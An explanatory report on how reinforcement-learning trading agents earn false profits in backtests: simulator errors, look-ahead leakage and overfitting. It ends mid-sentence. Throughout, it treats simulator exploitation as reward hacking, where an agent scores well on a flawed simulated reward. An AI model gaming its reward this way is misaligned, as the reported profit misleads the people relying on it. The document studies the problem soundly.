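# Simulator exploitation and backtest overfitting by trading agents trained to maximize profit

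## How trading agents are trained, and three ways a simulated profit can be false

A trading agent is a computer program that repeatedly decides what to buy and sell in a financial market. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. The reward is usually profit. Learning this way takes many bad trades, which would lose real money in a live market, so researchers train the agent in a simulator built from past market data. They then judge it by a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data.

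An agent can do very well in a simulator and earn nothing in the market, partly because most simulators leave out much of what happens to a real order.

### What happens to an order

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists all outstanding offers to buy and sell. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between the two. Suppose the bid is 199.95 and the ask is 200.05, with 300 shares on sale at 200.05 and another 400 at 200.10.

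A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which takes the best price available. A hundred shares cost 200.05 each. Selling them a second later brings in 199.95 each, so the trader loses ten cents a share even though the market has not moved. A market order for 500 shares costs slightly more per share, an average of 200.07, because only 300 shares are available at 200.05 and the other 200 cost 200.10. Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expected and the price they got.

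A patient trader sends a limit order instead, which sets the worst price the trader will accept. A limit order to buy at 199.95 joins the queue behind the buy orders already waiting at that price, and exchanges commonly execute the orders in each queue first in, first out. The trader may save ten cents a share, or may wait all day and get nothing. A fill is the execution of an order at a given price and quantity, and a limit order doesn't guarantee one.

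Large orders also move the price. Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, a paper from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, give the example of a pension fund that wants to reduce its holding in a stock. If it sells all the shares in one market order, the price falls and the fund gets a lower average price than it hoped for. This price change, caused by a trader's own orders, is called market impact. Traders usually limit it by splitting the order into smaller ones and placing them over time, but Sun, Wang and An (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading* that the price can move against the trader during the wait.

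### The training environment, step by step

Researchers model trading as a Markov decision process, a sequence of steps in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment typical of the field.

The state holds the cash in the account (b), the holdings (h), the current prices (p) and a set of indicators, which are numbers computed from past prices and volumes, such as how fast a price has been rising. With ten coins and six indicators for each, that comes to 81 numbers. The action (a) lists how many units of each coin to buy, with minus signs for sales. The environment then updates the account:

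- cash: bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − pₜ·aₜ
- holdings: hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ
- portfolio value: vₜ = bₜ + pₜ·hₜ
- reward: vₜ₊₁ − vₜ, less a fee of 0.3% of the value traded

The environment gets the remaining value, the next price pₜ₊₁, "by looking up the time series of market data". This price is read from the next row of a table, and it is the same whether the agent bought one coin or a million. An environment that plays back recorded prices, which do not react to the agent, is a replay simulator.

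*FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) follows one small trade through a similar environment. The agent has 100,000 in cash and ten shares priced at 200 each. It buys five more, and at the next step the price rises to 201. The agent now has 99,000 in cash and fifteen shares worth 3,015. Its portfolio has grown from 102,000 to 102,015, so the reward is 15. It would have gained 10 of that without trading, so the decision to buy earned 5.

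This example has no fee or spread. With a fee of 0.1% on each trade and the ten-cent spread from the order book above, buying the five shares and selling them one step later would make about 2.50, half the simulated profit. If the agent instead puts its whole 100,000 into the share, the environment sells it 500 shares at exactly 200 and then values them at 201, for a profit of 500. An agent with ten million would make 50,000 from the same one-dollar move. But the price of 201 comes from a history in which nobody placed these orders, and the order book above had only 700 shares on sale near the starting price.

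Jiang, Xu and Liang (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem*, explicitly assume zero slippage, meaning that every trade goes through at once at the last price, and zero market impact. They argue that this is close to reality when trading volume is high, and partly for that reason they restrict their agent to the eleven most-traded coins besides Bitcoin, which serves as the cash. This is a fair defence for a small account, but it gets weaker as the account grows, and they report at least fourfold returns in 50 days of simulated trading. *PRUDEX-Compass* (2023), a scheme for evaluating financial agents, uses an environment that also assumes little market impact.

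Users can fill some of these gaps. FinRL, an open-source library that supplies many of these environments, lets them set a fee and a spread. But *FinRL-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a more recent system from the same community, still lists instant fills, missing market impact and the missing order book among the many common gaps in backtests.

The alternative is an interactive simulator, in which prices or other traders respond to the agent's orders. ABIDES, the one that Vyetrenko and colleagues used, fills a simulated exchange with background programs that send their own orders, and all the orders together determine the price. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021) puts a learning agent into such a market. In one of its tasks, the agent wakes every ten seconds and chooses between a market order, a limit order and doing nothing. A big purchase pushes the price up in this market, which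 it can't do when the simulator replays real prices. But the other traders are invented, and when Vyetrenko and colleagues compared simulated markets with real ones on a long list of statistics, they found significant discrepancies.

### Scores and test periods

Raw profit is a poor score because an agent can raise it by taking more risk. Most studies therefore report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. An agent that beats the risk-free rate by 0.05% a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives an annualized ratio of about 0.8.

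A Sharpe ratio means little without the period it comes from. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *FinRL*, tested a combination of three learning algorithms on the thirty shares of the Dow Jones index from July 2020 to June 2021 and got a ratio of 2.81. High ratios were easy to get that year, when the Dow itself had a ratio of 2.02. By comparison, Yang and colleagues calculated that a fund tracking the broader S&P 500 index had a ratio of less than 0.9 over the nearly eight years to October 2025.

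To check that an agent has learned something general, researchers split the data into periods. The agent learns on the training period. The researchers compare settings on the validation period and keep the test period for one final measurement. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe this division in an earlier *FinRL* paper. The 2021 paper is less strict, because its pipeline lets users keep adjusting the settings during the "testing" window, which makes it a validation window. Data are in-sample for a strategy if anybody used them to fit or choose it, and out-of-sample otherwise.

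Because markets change, many studies repeat training and testing over successive periods. In walk-forward testing, the agent trains on a window of past data and trades the period just after it, then both windows move forward. Like a real trader, the agent has only past data to learn from. *AlphaZeroBeta* (Belyakov, 2026) evaluates a stock portfolio agent this way over 2014 to 2024. Gort and colleagues object that each validation period shows only one market situation, so an agent can look good because the market happened to be rising. Testing over more windows helps, but they all come from the same historical sequence of events.

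### Three kinds of false profit

An agent that makes a large profit in a backtest may earn nothing when it trades with real money. The cause may be bad luck or a change in the market, but the backtest profit may also have been false from the start.

**Simulator exploitation** is earning simulated profit from an error in the simulator, where that profit would not be available in a real market. For example, if a household plans its shopping with an app that leaves out delivery charges, the cheapest plan in the app may well be forty separate orders from forty shops. The app's arithmetic is correct, but the delivery charges would make the plan ruinously expensive. Similarly, a trading agent may learn to trade at every step if its simulator leaves out the cost of the spread.

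**Look-ahead leakage** occurs when a simulated decision uses information that was not available at that moment. It is often hard to spot in market data. For example, Apple published its results for the quarter that ended on 25 June 2022 on 28 July, so if a data table lists those results under June, a simulated trader can use them a month early. *FinRL-Meta* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) guards against this by withholding such figures until 1 September.

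Survivorship bias, the habit of simulating the past with only those companies that are still around, belongs under the same heading. The 2021 FinRL test took the Dow's members as of 1 July 2020 and trained on their prices from 2009 onwards. In 2009 nobody knew which companies would be in the index eleven years later. (The test year began on the day of the list, so the flaw touches the training there and leaves the test period clean.)

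**Backtest overfitting** is choosing or training a strategy so closely on one stretch of past data that its result reflects chance and does not recur. A commuter who tries twenty routes to work, one morning each, and adopts the fastest has probably picked a decent route that also had lucky traffic lights that morning, so it will be slower next week. Researchers make the same mistake when they train an agent with many different settings and random seeds and report the best result. The more combinations they try, the more luck tends to inflate that result.

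People confuse these problems partly because each produces a good backtest followed by disappointing results. The terminology adds to the confusion. Gort and colleagues describe authors who go back and forth between the training and test periods, call this "information leakage", and name it as a common cause of backtest overfitting. Liu and colleagues apply the same term to repeated retraining. The term fits in one sense, because knowledge of the test period reaches the strategy through the researcher. But this report counts such cases as overfitting, because the error lies in how the strategy was chosen, and no simulated trade need depend on a price from its own future.

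Other cases can be described as either a simulator error or look-ahead leakage, and the profit is false either way. *MTS* (2025), a framework for agents that can also sell short, sets each transaction price to the previous day's closing price. A trader who decides after the close can no longer get that price, so the simulator has allowed an impossible fill. If we instead assume the trader placed the order before the close, any use of the closing price in the decision is look-ahead leakage.

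The usual check is to run the agent in the same simulator on a year of data that nobody has looked at, which catches only one of the three. An overfitted profit should shrink or vanish. A profit from free trading will remain, because trading is just as free in the new year. A profit from leaked information will also remain if the same faulty procedure was used to prepare the new data. A good out-of-sample backtest is therefore evidence against overfitting, but it provides very little evidence about whether the simulator is accurate.

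In AI research, reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the stated reward in ways its designers did not intend. Simulator exploitation is the plainest case of it in trading.

### A short history

The idea of training a program directly on trading profit is older than deep learning. Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, simulated trading in the S&P 500 on monthly data from 1970 to 1994, only 300 months. Moody and Saffell (2001), in *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement*, set out the approach more fully. Earlier systems forecast prices and then worked out trades, whereas theirs learned the trading rule without a forecast. Reinforcement learning was attractive because it deals with chains of decisions, and trading costs depend on what one already holds, so each decision affects the next.

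Interactive simulation goes back just as far. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces the first learning market maker to work by Chan and Shelton in 2001. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and theirs traded with simulated informed and uninformed traders. In 2006 Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns applied reinforcement learning to executing large orders, using recorded Nasdaq order books.

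Trading agents began using deep neural networks in the following decade, and from 2020 FinRL made the full training setup available to anyone with a laptop. Its contests between 2023 and 2025 drew 200 participants from 22 countries, according to Wang and colleagues. A shared environment makes results easier to compare, but it can also spread one convenient assumption about how orders are filled to many studies.

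Since 2023 researchers have also built traders out of large language models, which read news and company reports and propose trades. *NextFund* (2026), a platform for tracking such agents, cites FinMem, TradingAgents and QuantAgent among others. Many of these systems use a ready-made model without training it on profit, although one task in the 2024 FinRL contest used market feedback as the reward. Backtesting language-model traders raises a new problem, because a model whose training text runs to 2025 may already have been trained on reports of how share prices moved in 2024.

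## Why training finds the errors in a market simulator

A trading agent learns from its simulated profit, and the learning algorithm can't tell which part of that profit is false. It helps to split the simulated score of a policy (the agent's rule for choosing a trade in each situation) into three parts:

simulated score = true performance + simulator error + sampling noise

True performance is what the policy would earn on average in the real market. Simulator error is the policy's average profit in the simulator minus its true performance, so it is positive when the simulator overstates the policy's profit. Sampling noise is the part of the measured profit that is due to chance in the stretch of data used.

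Training looks for the policy with the highest score, which is the sum of true performance, simulator error (profit the real market would not pay) and luck. The winner usually benefits from all three. Suppose the three parts vary independently across policies, each following a bell curve, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 2 percentage points of yearly return. Their variances are 1, 4 and 4, and each part contributes to an unusually high score in proportion to its variance. If a policy scores 9 points above average, then on average 1 of those points comes from true performance, 4 from simulator error and 4 from luck.

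Now run that policy on fresh data from the same simulator. The luck does not repeat, so the expected score drops from 9 points above average to 5. A researcher might conclude that overfitting explained 4 points and that the other 5 are real, when only 1 of them is. Training on far more data would not fix this, because with the noise gone, a policy 5 points above average still owes 4 of them to the simulator. (The noise grows more troublesome as researchers compare more trials, which is a statistical problem of its own.)

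I made these numbers up, and in practice the parts may not be independent. But in any simulator, an error misleads training only if its size differs between policies. If a simulator overstated every return by exactly 3 points, the ranking of policies would still be correct.

A replay simulator is more accurate for some policies than for others. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) points out that a replayed order book is perfect by definition as long as the agent places no orders, and should stay accurate when the agent's orders are small, if small orders hardly affect other traders. The error comes from the agent's own trading and tends to grow with it, so training that rewards more trading pushes the agent away from the policies that the simulator models accurately.

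### Profit from a price that never moves

Suppose the true price of a share stays at 100 all day, with a bid of 99.95 and an ask of 100.05. A trade happens at the ask if the buyer is in a hurry and at the bid if the seller is. If both are equally likely, the recorded price jumps at random between 99.95 and 100.05, which traders call bid-ask bounce.

An agent starts training in a simulator that fills every order at the last recorded price. At first it trades more or less at random. After each purchase, the next recorded price is either 99.95 or 100.05, so on average the agent gains 0.05 if it bought at 99.95 and loses 0.05 if it bought at 100.05. Training therefore shifts it towards buying after a low price and selling after a high one, and each round trip earns 0.10.

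The agent waits two recorded trades on average for a low price and another two for a high one. With one recorded price a minute over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, it makes about 97 round trips and earns about 9.75 per share, a return of nearly 10% a day, although the share's true price never moved.

A real trader who follows the same signals with market orders buys at 100.05, sells at 99.95, and loses 0.10 per round trip. *Relation between Bid-Ask Spread, Impact and Volatility in Double Auction Markets* likewise puts the cost of an isolated market order at half the spread. True performance is −0.10 per round trip and simulator error is +0.20, with almost no sampling noise.

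A trading fee can remove the profit from this error. A fee of 0.05% on each trade takes 0.10 per round trip, which is the whole profit. A fee of 0.03% leaves 0.04, so the agent still gains by trading. The bounce matters much less to an agent that trades on daily closing prices, because five cents is tiny compared with an ordinary day's price movement.

### Orders too large for the market

Market impact is harder to fix with a fee, because it depends on the size of the order. Studies of many markets have found that the average price change caused by a large order follows the square-root law:

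I = Y σ √(Q/V)

Here, I is the price change by the end of the order, σ is the daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns), Q is the order size, V is the daily trading volume, and Y is a constant of roughly 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

The trader doesn't pay the full impact on every share, because the first shares trade before the price has moved much. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) derives an average cost of two-thirds of the final impact when the trading rate is constant.

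Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a share will rise by 20 basis points (0.2%). The share has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $100 million, and Y is 1. An order for 1% of daily volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01, or 20 basis points. The average cost is two-thirds of that, or 13.3 basis points, so the agent keeps 6.7 basis points.

| Order, as share of daily volume | Profit in a simulator without impact | Average impact cost | Profit after impact |
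|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $500 | 6.7 basis points | $333 |
| 1% | $2,000 | 13.3 basis points | $667 |
| 2.25% | $4,500 | 20 basis points | $0 |
| 4% | $8,000 | 26.7 basis points | −$2,667 |
| 10% | $20,000 | 42.2 basis points | −$22,164 |

True profit peaks when the order is 1% of daily volume and falls to zero at 2.25%. With x = Q/V, profit is proportional to x(20 − 133.3√x), and its slope, 20 − 200√x, reaches zero at x = 0.01. In the simulator, every extra dollar earns the same 20 basis points, so profit keeps rising with order size and the best policy is to spend all available cash. A flat fee of 10 basis points would halve the simulated profit at every size, but the largest order would still look best.

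Even at the order size that maximizes true profit, the simulator reports three times that profit. The same ratio applies beyond this example. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) calculates that under square-root impact, the optimal strategy for a sizeable order loses two-thirds of its edge to impact. The table also understates the agent's costs, because it counts only the cost of buying. If selling costs the same amount, the most profitable size and the break-even size both fall to a quarter of their values in the table, about 0.25% and 0.56% of daily volume.

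The square-root shape of price impact has strong support. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) estimated the exponent separately in 2,299 cases, using records of every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. The average was 0.489. Their estimation method has a slight bias, so it also gave 0.489 for simulated data with an exponent of exactly one-half.

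*The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, argues that price impact is mechanical, and not the result of funds buying on good news that would have raised the price anyway. It finds that the impact follows a square-root law even for the small individual orders into which traders split a large one.

The constant Y is much less certain. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.5 to 1. Sato and Kanazawa's average was 0.84 across stocks but 1.50 across traders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimates 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, but this is only one stock, and the study had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous records. The profit in the example would peak at 4% of daily volume and vanish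 at 9% if Y were 0.5, but would peak at 0.44% and vanish at 1% if Y were 1.5.

According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the law applies only to orders that make up a small fraction of volume and that traders execute neither too fast nor too slowly, so the last row of the table is a rough guide at best.

Even when trading real money, a trader may not notice the missing cost quickly. *Impact is not just volatility* (2019) notes that an order's average impact is very small compared with the uncertainty about the price during execution, although impact dominates the costs of large portfolios. In the example, an impact of 20 basis points has to be detected against a daily volatility of 200 basis points.

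Market impact doesn't explain every disappointing result. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) applies the same impact law to funds that follow price trends and finds the cost too small to account for their lost profits. Adding an impact formula to a simulator can also create a new error, because some formulas permit dynamic arbitrage, in which a trader starts and ends with no holdings and profits only from its own impact.

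### Limit orders that fill too easily

An agent can try to avoid paying the spread by using limit orders. A simple simulator fills a limit order whenever the price touches its limit, as if the agent were always at the front of the queue. In *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) name several trading studies that rely on this assumption and argue that it does not hold in general.

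Suppose the agent offers to buy at 199.95 when other traders' orders for 1,000 shares are already queued at that price. Traders then sell 300 shares at 199.95, and the price rises. The simple simulator fills the agent's order and records a profit. In the real market, those 300 shares would go to traders ahead of the agent in the queue, and the agent would get nothing. If sellers instead fill every order at 199.95 and the price then drops, the agent certainly gets its shares, just as they lose value.

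For example, suppose the midpoint between bid and ask is 200 and is equally likely to move next to 200.10 or 199.90. Before it moves, a few shares trade at 199.95, the price of the agent's buy order. If the midpoint then falls, the order has filled and the agent has lost 0.05 per share against the new midpoint. If the midpoint rises, the agent has gained 0.15 per share, but only if the order filled. The simple simulator fills the order in both cases, for an average profit of 0.05 per share.

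In a real queue, the order fills before a rise only some of the time. The agent breaks even if the order fills before one rise in three, and loses 0.0175 per order placed if it fills before one in ten.

Albers and colleagues placed 232,897 minimum-size orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance over one week to test how real orders fill. They used no forecast to time the orders, and cancelled an order only when the price moved away from it. Orders that were more likely to fill had worse returns afterwards. When the queues of buyers and sellers were equally long, about half the orders filled. In the toy market above, a fill rate of one half would mean that orders fill only when the price is about to fall.

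Estimating fill rates from historical records does not solve the problem, because the records reflect traders' decisions to cancel orders for private reasons as well as the chance that an order left in the queue would fill. Albers and colleagues cite a study of other traders' orders that found a fill rate below 2% in the same situation.

In *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection*, Lalor and Swishchuk (2024) ran a simple strategy for one day in each of four heavily traded futures contracts. The next price change went against the trader after 82% of fills in S&P 500 futures, 66% in Nasdaq 100 futures, 83% in crude oil and 89% in ten-year Treasury notes. These fills came from a trading platform's simulator, which gives each order an imaginary place in the real queue, so they are weaker evidence than the Binance experiment, but the explanation is the same for both. Many academic models generate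 price moves and incoming orders independently, which leaves out most of the bad fills and inflates the profit.

Training makes this error worse because the agent can learn when false fills are most profitable. A long queue of buyers and a short queue of sellers often come before a price rise. In the simple simulator, the agent can therefore profit by joining the long queue, where its order fills immediately, before the price rises. In a real market, an order at the back of that queue seldom fills, and when it does, the price is likely to drop.

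More careful simulators track the agent's place in the queue, but they may have to estimate it. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained a market maker on reconstructed order books that gave the total size of each queue but didn't show which orders traders had cancelled. It assumed that cancellations were spread evenly along the queue, an assumption that determines how fast the agent moves forward and that Albers and colleagues call problematic.

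### When a better simulated score means a worse policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when training on an imperfect reward could make an agent worse. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B under one reward but lower under the other. For example, a household might value three clean rooms equally but reward its robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot would score higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the household would prefer to have those two cleaned.

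With trading agents, the reward is often roughly right, since the owner does want profit, and the simulated market is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition to this case. A world model is an approximation of how an environment responds to an agent's actions, so a market simulator is one. The reward stays the same, and the model is exploitable if there are policies A and B such that:

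- in the model, A has a higher expected total reward than B
- in the real environment, B has a higher expected total reward than A

In the bid-ask example, A is trading on the bounce and B is doing nothing. In the impact example, A could be an order for 2% of daily volume and B an order for 1%.

The paper's main result covers policies that give a probability for each action in each state. It applies to any set of policies that contains an "open subset", which means that the set includes some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment to its probabilities. For such a set, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or all of them score the same in the model or in reality.

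The proof compares the small adjustments that improve a policy's score in the model with those that improve it in reality. If some adjustment raises the score in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after it are the pair A and B. If no adjustment in the open subset does this, the mathematical form of the scores implies that the two rankings agree everywhere.

The theorem rules out a harmless kind of difference between the two rankings, in which the model gives equal scores to policies that really differ but never reverses their order. This holds even among policies close to the best. But the reversal it guarantees may be tiny, and training may never reach it. Skalse and colleagues, who proved the matching theorem for rewards, write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

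The two theories differ for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that for such sets, an imperfect reward that is safe and still informative always exists. The 2026 paper adds a small condition that their proof relies on but their theorem does not state. It also shows that no such general guarantee exists for world models. In its counterexample, however, every possible world model ranks the three policies in the same order, so there is nothing to exploit.

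The paper also shows that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, with the same two policies and a suitably chosen second reward, but not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation. This supports treating simulator exploitation as a form of reward hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a reversal as reward hacking only if the trained policy does worse than a base policy on the true reward. In the impact example, an agent that moves from orders of 1% of daily volume to 1.5% raises its simulated profit but lowers its real profit. If the base policy is a trader whose usual orders are 0.25% of daily volume, the agent still earns more real profit than that trader until its orders pass about 1.87%.

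### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

The 2026 paper offers a more hopeful result for agents that don't look far ahead. It ignores reversals unless the gap between the two policies is larger than some tolerance ε both in the model and in reality. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any event at the next step. If the agent multiplies the value of rewards by γ for each step of delay, its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. No reversal larger than ε can occur if this horizon is at most:

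H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If δ is 1% and ε is 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, then H is 11 steps. If the agent's horizon is 100 steps, a model with the same δ could produce a reversal of almost 50, about half of the most the agent could earn.

This guarantee is of little use for the trading errors above, because δ does not measure the size of an error in money. In the bid-ask example, a purchase after a low price costs 99.95 in the simulator and 100.05 in the market, both with certainty. The two outcomes never coincide, so δ is 1, its maximum, and it would still be 1 if the prices differed by ten dollars. H is then 1 + ε. For an agent with a horizon of 100 steps, the guarantee would rule out only reversals larger than 99 out of a possible 100.

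Trading environments also violate some of the theorems' assumptions. Both papers assume a finite number of states and actions. In Abbade and Costa's stock-trading environment, the state includes continuous quantities such as returns, and the action for each stock is any number from −1 to 1. This may be a minor problem, because real prices move in fixed steps and orders have a minimum size. A more serious problem is that the agent can't see everything that determines the next price, such as other traders' plans. The 2026 paper leaves such partly hidden environments to future work.

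The theorem about large policy sets also does not guarantee a reversal when the agent is a neural network. The theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open subset, which requires being able to adjust the action probabilities in each state separately. A state in the cryptocurrency environment of Gort and colleagues consists of 81 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 10²⁴ states. No trading network has that many adjustable parameters, so the set of policies it can represent is too limited to contain an open subset.

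We can show without a theorem that a simulator with free fills or no market impact is exploitable, by writing down the two policies ourselves. These simulators also reward the false profit immediately and consistently, so ordinary training has a good chance of finding it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimization. Abbade and Costa, for example, limit a trading agent's policies by capping each trade at a fraction of daily volume. In the impact example, an agent trained without impact costs would trade up to any cap. A cap of 1% would happen to give it the highest real profit, while a cap of 5% would make it lose money on average. To choose a good cap, the designer needs a decent estimate of market impact, which the simulator left out.

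## The statistics of choosing the best of many backtests

Luck is one of the three parts of a simulated score, and the more strategies a researcher compares, the luckier the winner is likely to be. If a hundred people flip a coin each day for a year to decide whether to buy or sell a share, the record of whoever finishes first will look like skill. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated how good such a record looks on average.

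### How lucky the winner gets

A strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is zero will still have a measured ratio that differs from zero by chance. If σ is the standard deviation of one day's return, the average of n daily returns has a standard error of σ/√n. Dividing by σ and multiplying by √252 to annualize gives √(252/n), which is 1/√y for a backtest of y years. So with one year of data, the annualized ratio has a standard error of 1. Using hourly returns would not reduce this error, because the larger number of observations is offset by the larger factor needed to annualize.

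If N such strategies have independent, normally distributed returns and each is tested on one year of data, their measured ratios are N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Z(x) be the probability that a draw falls below x, and let Z⁻¹ be the inverse of Z. A reasonable first guess for the largest draw is α = Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N), the value that one draw in N exceeds on average. For 100 strategies, α is the 99th percentile, or 2.33.

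This guess is a little low, because the winner sometimes lands far above α. For large N, the winner's distance from α approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail. Its scale is β = Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) − α, where e is 2.718, and its average is γβ, where γ is about 0.577. Adding that average to α gives the formula:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

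For 100 strategies, this is 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 = 2.53. On average, the best of 100 worthless strategies will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on one year of data, and the best of ten will have one of 1.57.

For a backtest of y years, the expected best Sharpe ratio is the formula's result divided by √y. With 45 strategies the formula gives 2.24, and √5 is also 2.24, so the expected best ratio over five years is 1.0.

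### How long a backtest has to be

The same formula gives a minimum backtest length. Pick a Sharpe ratio S that the best worthless strategy should not exceed on average, and solve for the number of years:

minimum length = (E[max] / S)²

| Independent trials | Expected best ratio on one year of data | Years needed to bring it down to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
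| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 14.9 |

With five years of data and 45 independent configurations, the best Sharpe ratio found by luck averages 1.0, but the chance that it exceeds 1.0 is only about 44%. It takes nearly 200 trials to push that chance above 90%, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1 by luck. Still, a researcher who wants less than a 5% chance of finding such a ratio by luck can try only four configurations. The paper does call its minimum backtest length a necessary but not sufficient condition.

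The winner's out-of-sample performance depends on whether its returns depend on its past returns. If they don't, its expected ratio drops back to zero. Bailey and colleagues also simulated random walks that had to end where they started. The winners there lost money out-of-sample, because a path that rose in the first half had to fall in the second to return to its starting point.

"Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism" also simulates strategies whose cumulative profit drifts back towards a long-run level. Those chosen for their good backtests tended to lose money afterwards, and the paper concludes that a good backtest with no control for overfitting points to future losses. It says this drift is common among hedge funds, but the simulations assume it. For a strategy without it, the safer prediction is a true Sharpe ratio near zero before trading costs and lower after them.

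### The probability of backtest overfitting

In practice, strategies are rarely independent and returns are rarely normal. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, avoid both assumptions by asking whether picking the in-sample winner does any good. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the estimated chance that the strategy ranked best in-sample ranks below the median out-of-sample. Their procedure for estimating it, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, needs only a table of returns with a column for each strategy tried. Here is an invented one, in per cent:

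| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 8 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Quarter 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Quarter 3 | −4 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Quarter 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first step is to cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. Each quarter can be a block here, though a real block would contain many days. The second step is to list every way to use half of the blocks as in-sample data and the other half as out-of-sample data, which gives six splits for four blocks.

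Suppose quarters 1 and 2 are in-sample. Strategy A has the highest total return over those quarters, 13. Researchers would normally compare Sharpe ratios, but totals are easier to check by hand. In quarters 3 and 4, A returns −7, compared with 8 for B, 5 for C and −1 for D. A has rank 1, counting up from the worst.

Dividing the rank by the number of strategies plus one gives a relative rank ω of 1/5, or 0.2. The logit, ln(ω/(1 − ω)), is then −1.39. A logit is negative when the winner lands below the median and positive when it lands above. The other splits work the same way:

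| In-sample quarters | Winner | Winner's rank out-of-sample | ω | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 of 4 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 1 of 4 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 1 and 3 | B | 2 of 4 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 2 and 4 | C | 3 of 4 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 4 | C | 3 of 4 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 2 and 3 | B | 2 of 4 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

Four of the six logits are negative, so the PBO is 67%. The winners made 1.7 on average out-of-sample, while a strategy picked at random would have made 3.4. C is the best strategy over the whole year, and it did fairly well out-of-sample both times it was chosen. The PBO measures how often picking the in-sample winner fails on this table, so it shouldn't be read as an assessment of C.

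If every column were pure luck, the in-sample winner would be equally likely to land in either half of the out-of-sample ranking, so the PBO should be around 50%. Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 monthly trading rules on a random series of 1,000 daily prices. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the PBO was 55%. They then planted a real effect by raising the average return on the first five days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%. They also suggest rejecting anything with a PBO above 5%, which would rule out the real effect too.

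"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" recommends dividing the table of backtest returns into 16 blocks for most uses, which gives 12,870 splits, and puts the error in the estimated probability below one percentage point. That figure treats the splits as independent observations, but they are all rearrangements of the same 16 blocks. The paper's check on simulated data averaged the estimate over 1,000 tables for each setting and compared it with a theoretical value. The average error was 2.1 percentage points and the largest was 9.9, with the estimates nearly always too pessimistic. A researcher with only one table can expect a larger error than these averages suggest.

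A high probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) can also be harmless. If all the strategies are equally profitable, the backtest winner's out-of-sample rank depends on luck, so the PBO is high even though any of them would make money.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Economist Halbert White's reality check (2000) tests whether the best of many strategies beat a benchmark only by luck. It adjusts every strategy's record so that none beats the benchmark on average, then resamples the history in blocks many times and records the best result each time. If these results rarely exceed the real winner's, luck is a poor explanation for its performance. The test uses the same blocks of dates for every strategy, which accounts for correlation between them, but it becomes slow with thousands of strategies.

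Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a formula that needs only a few summary numbers:

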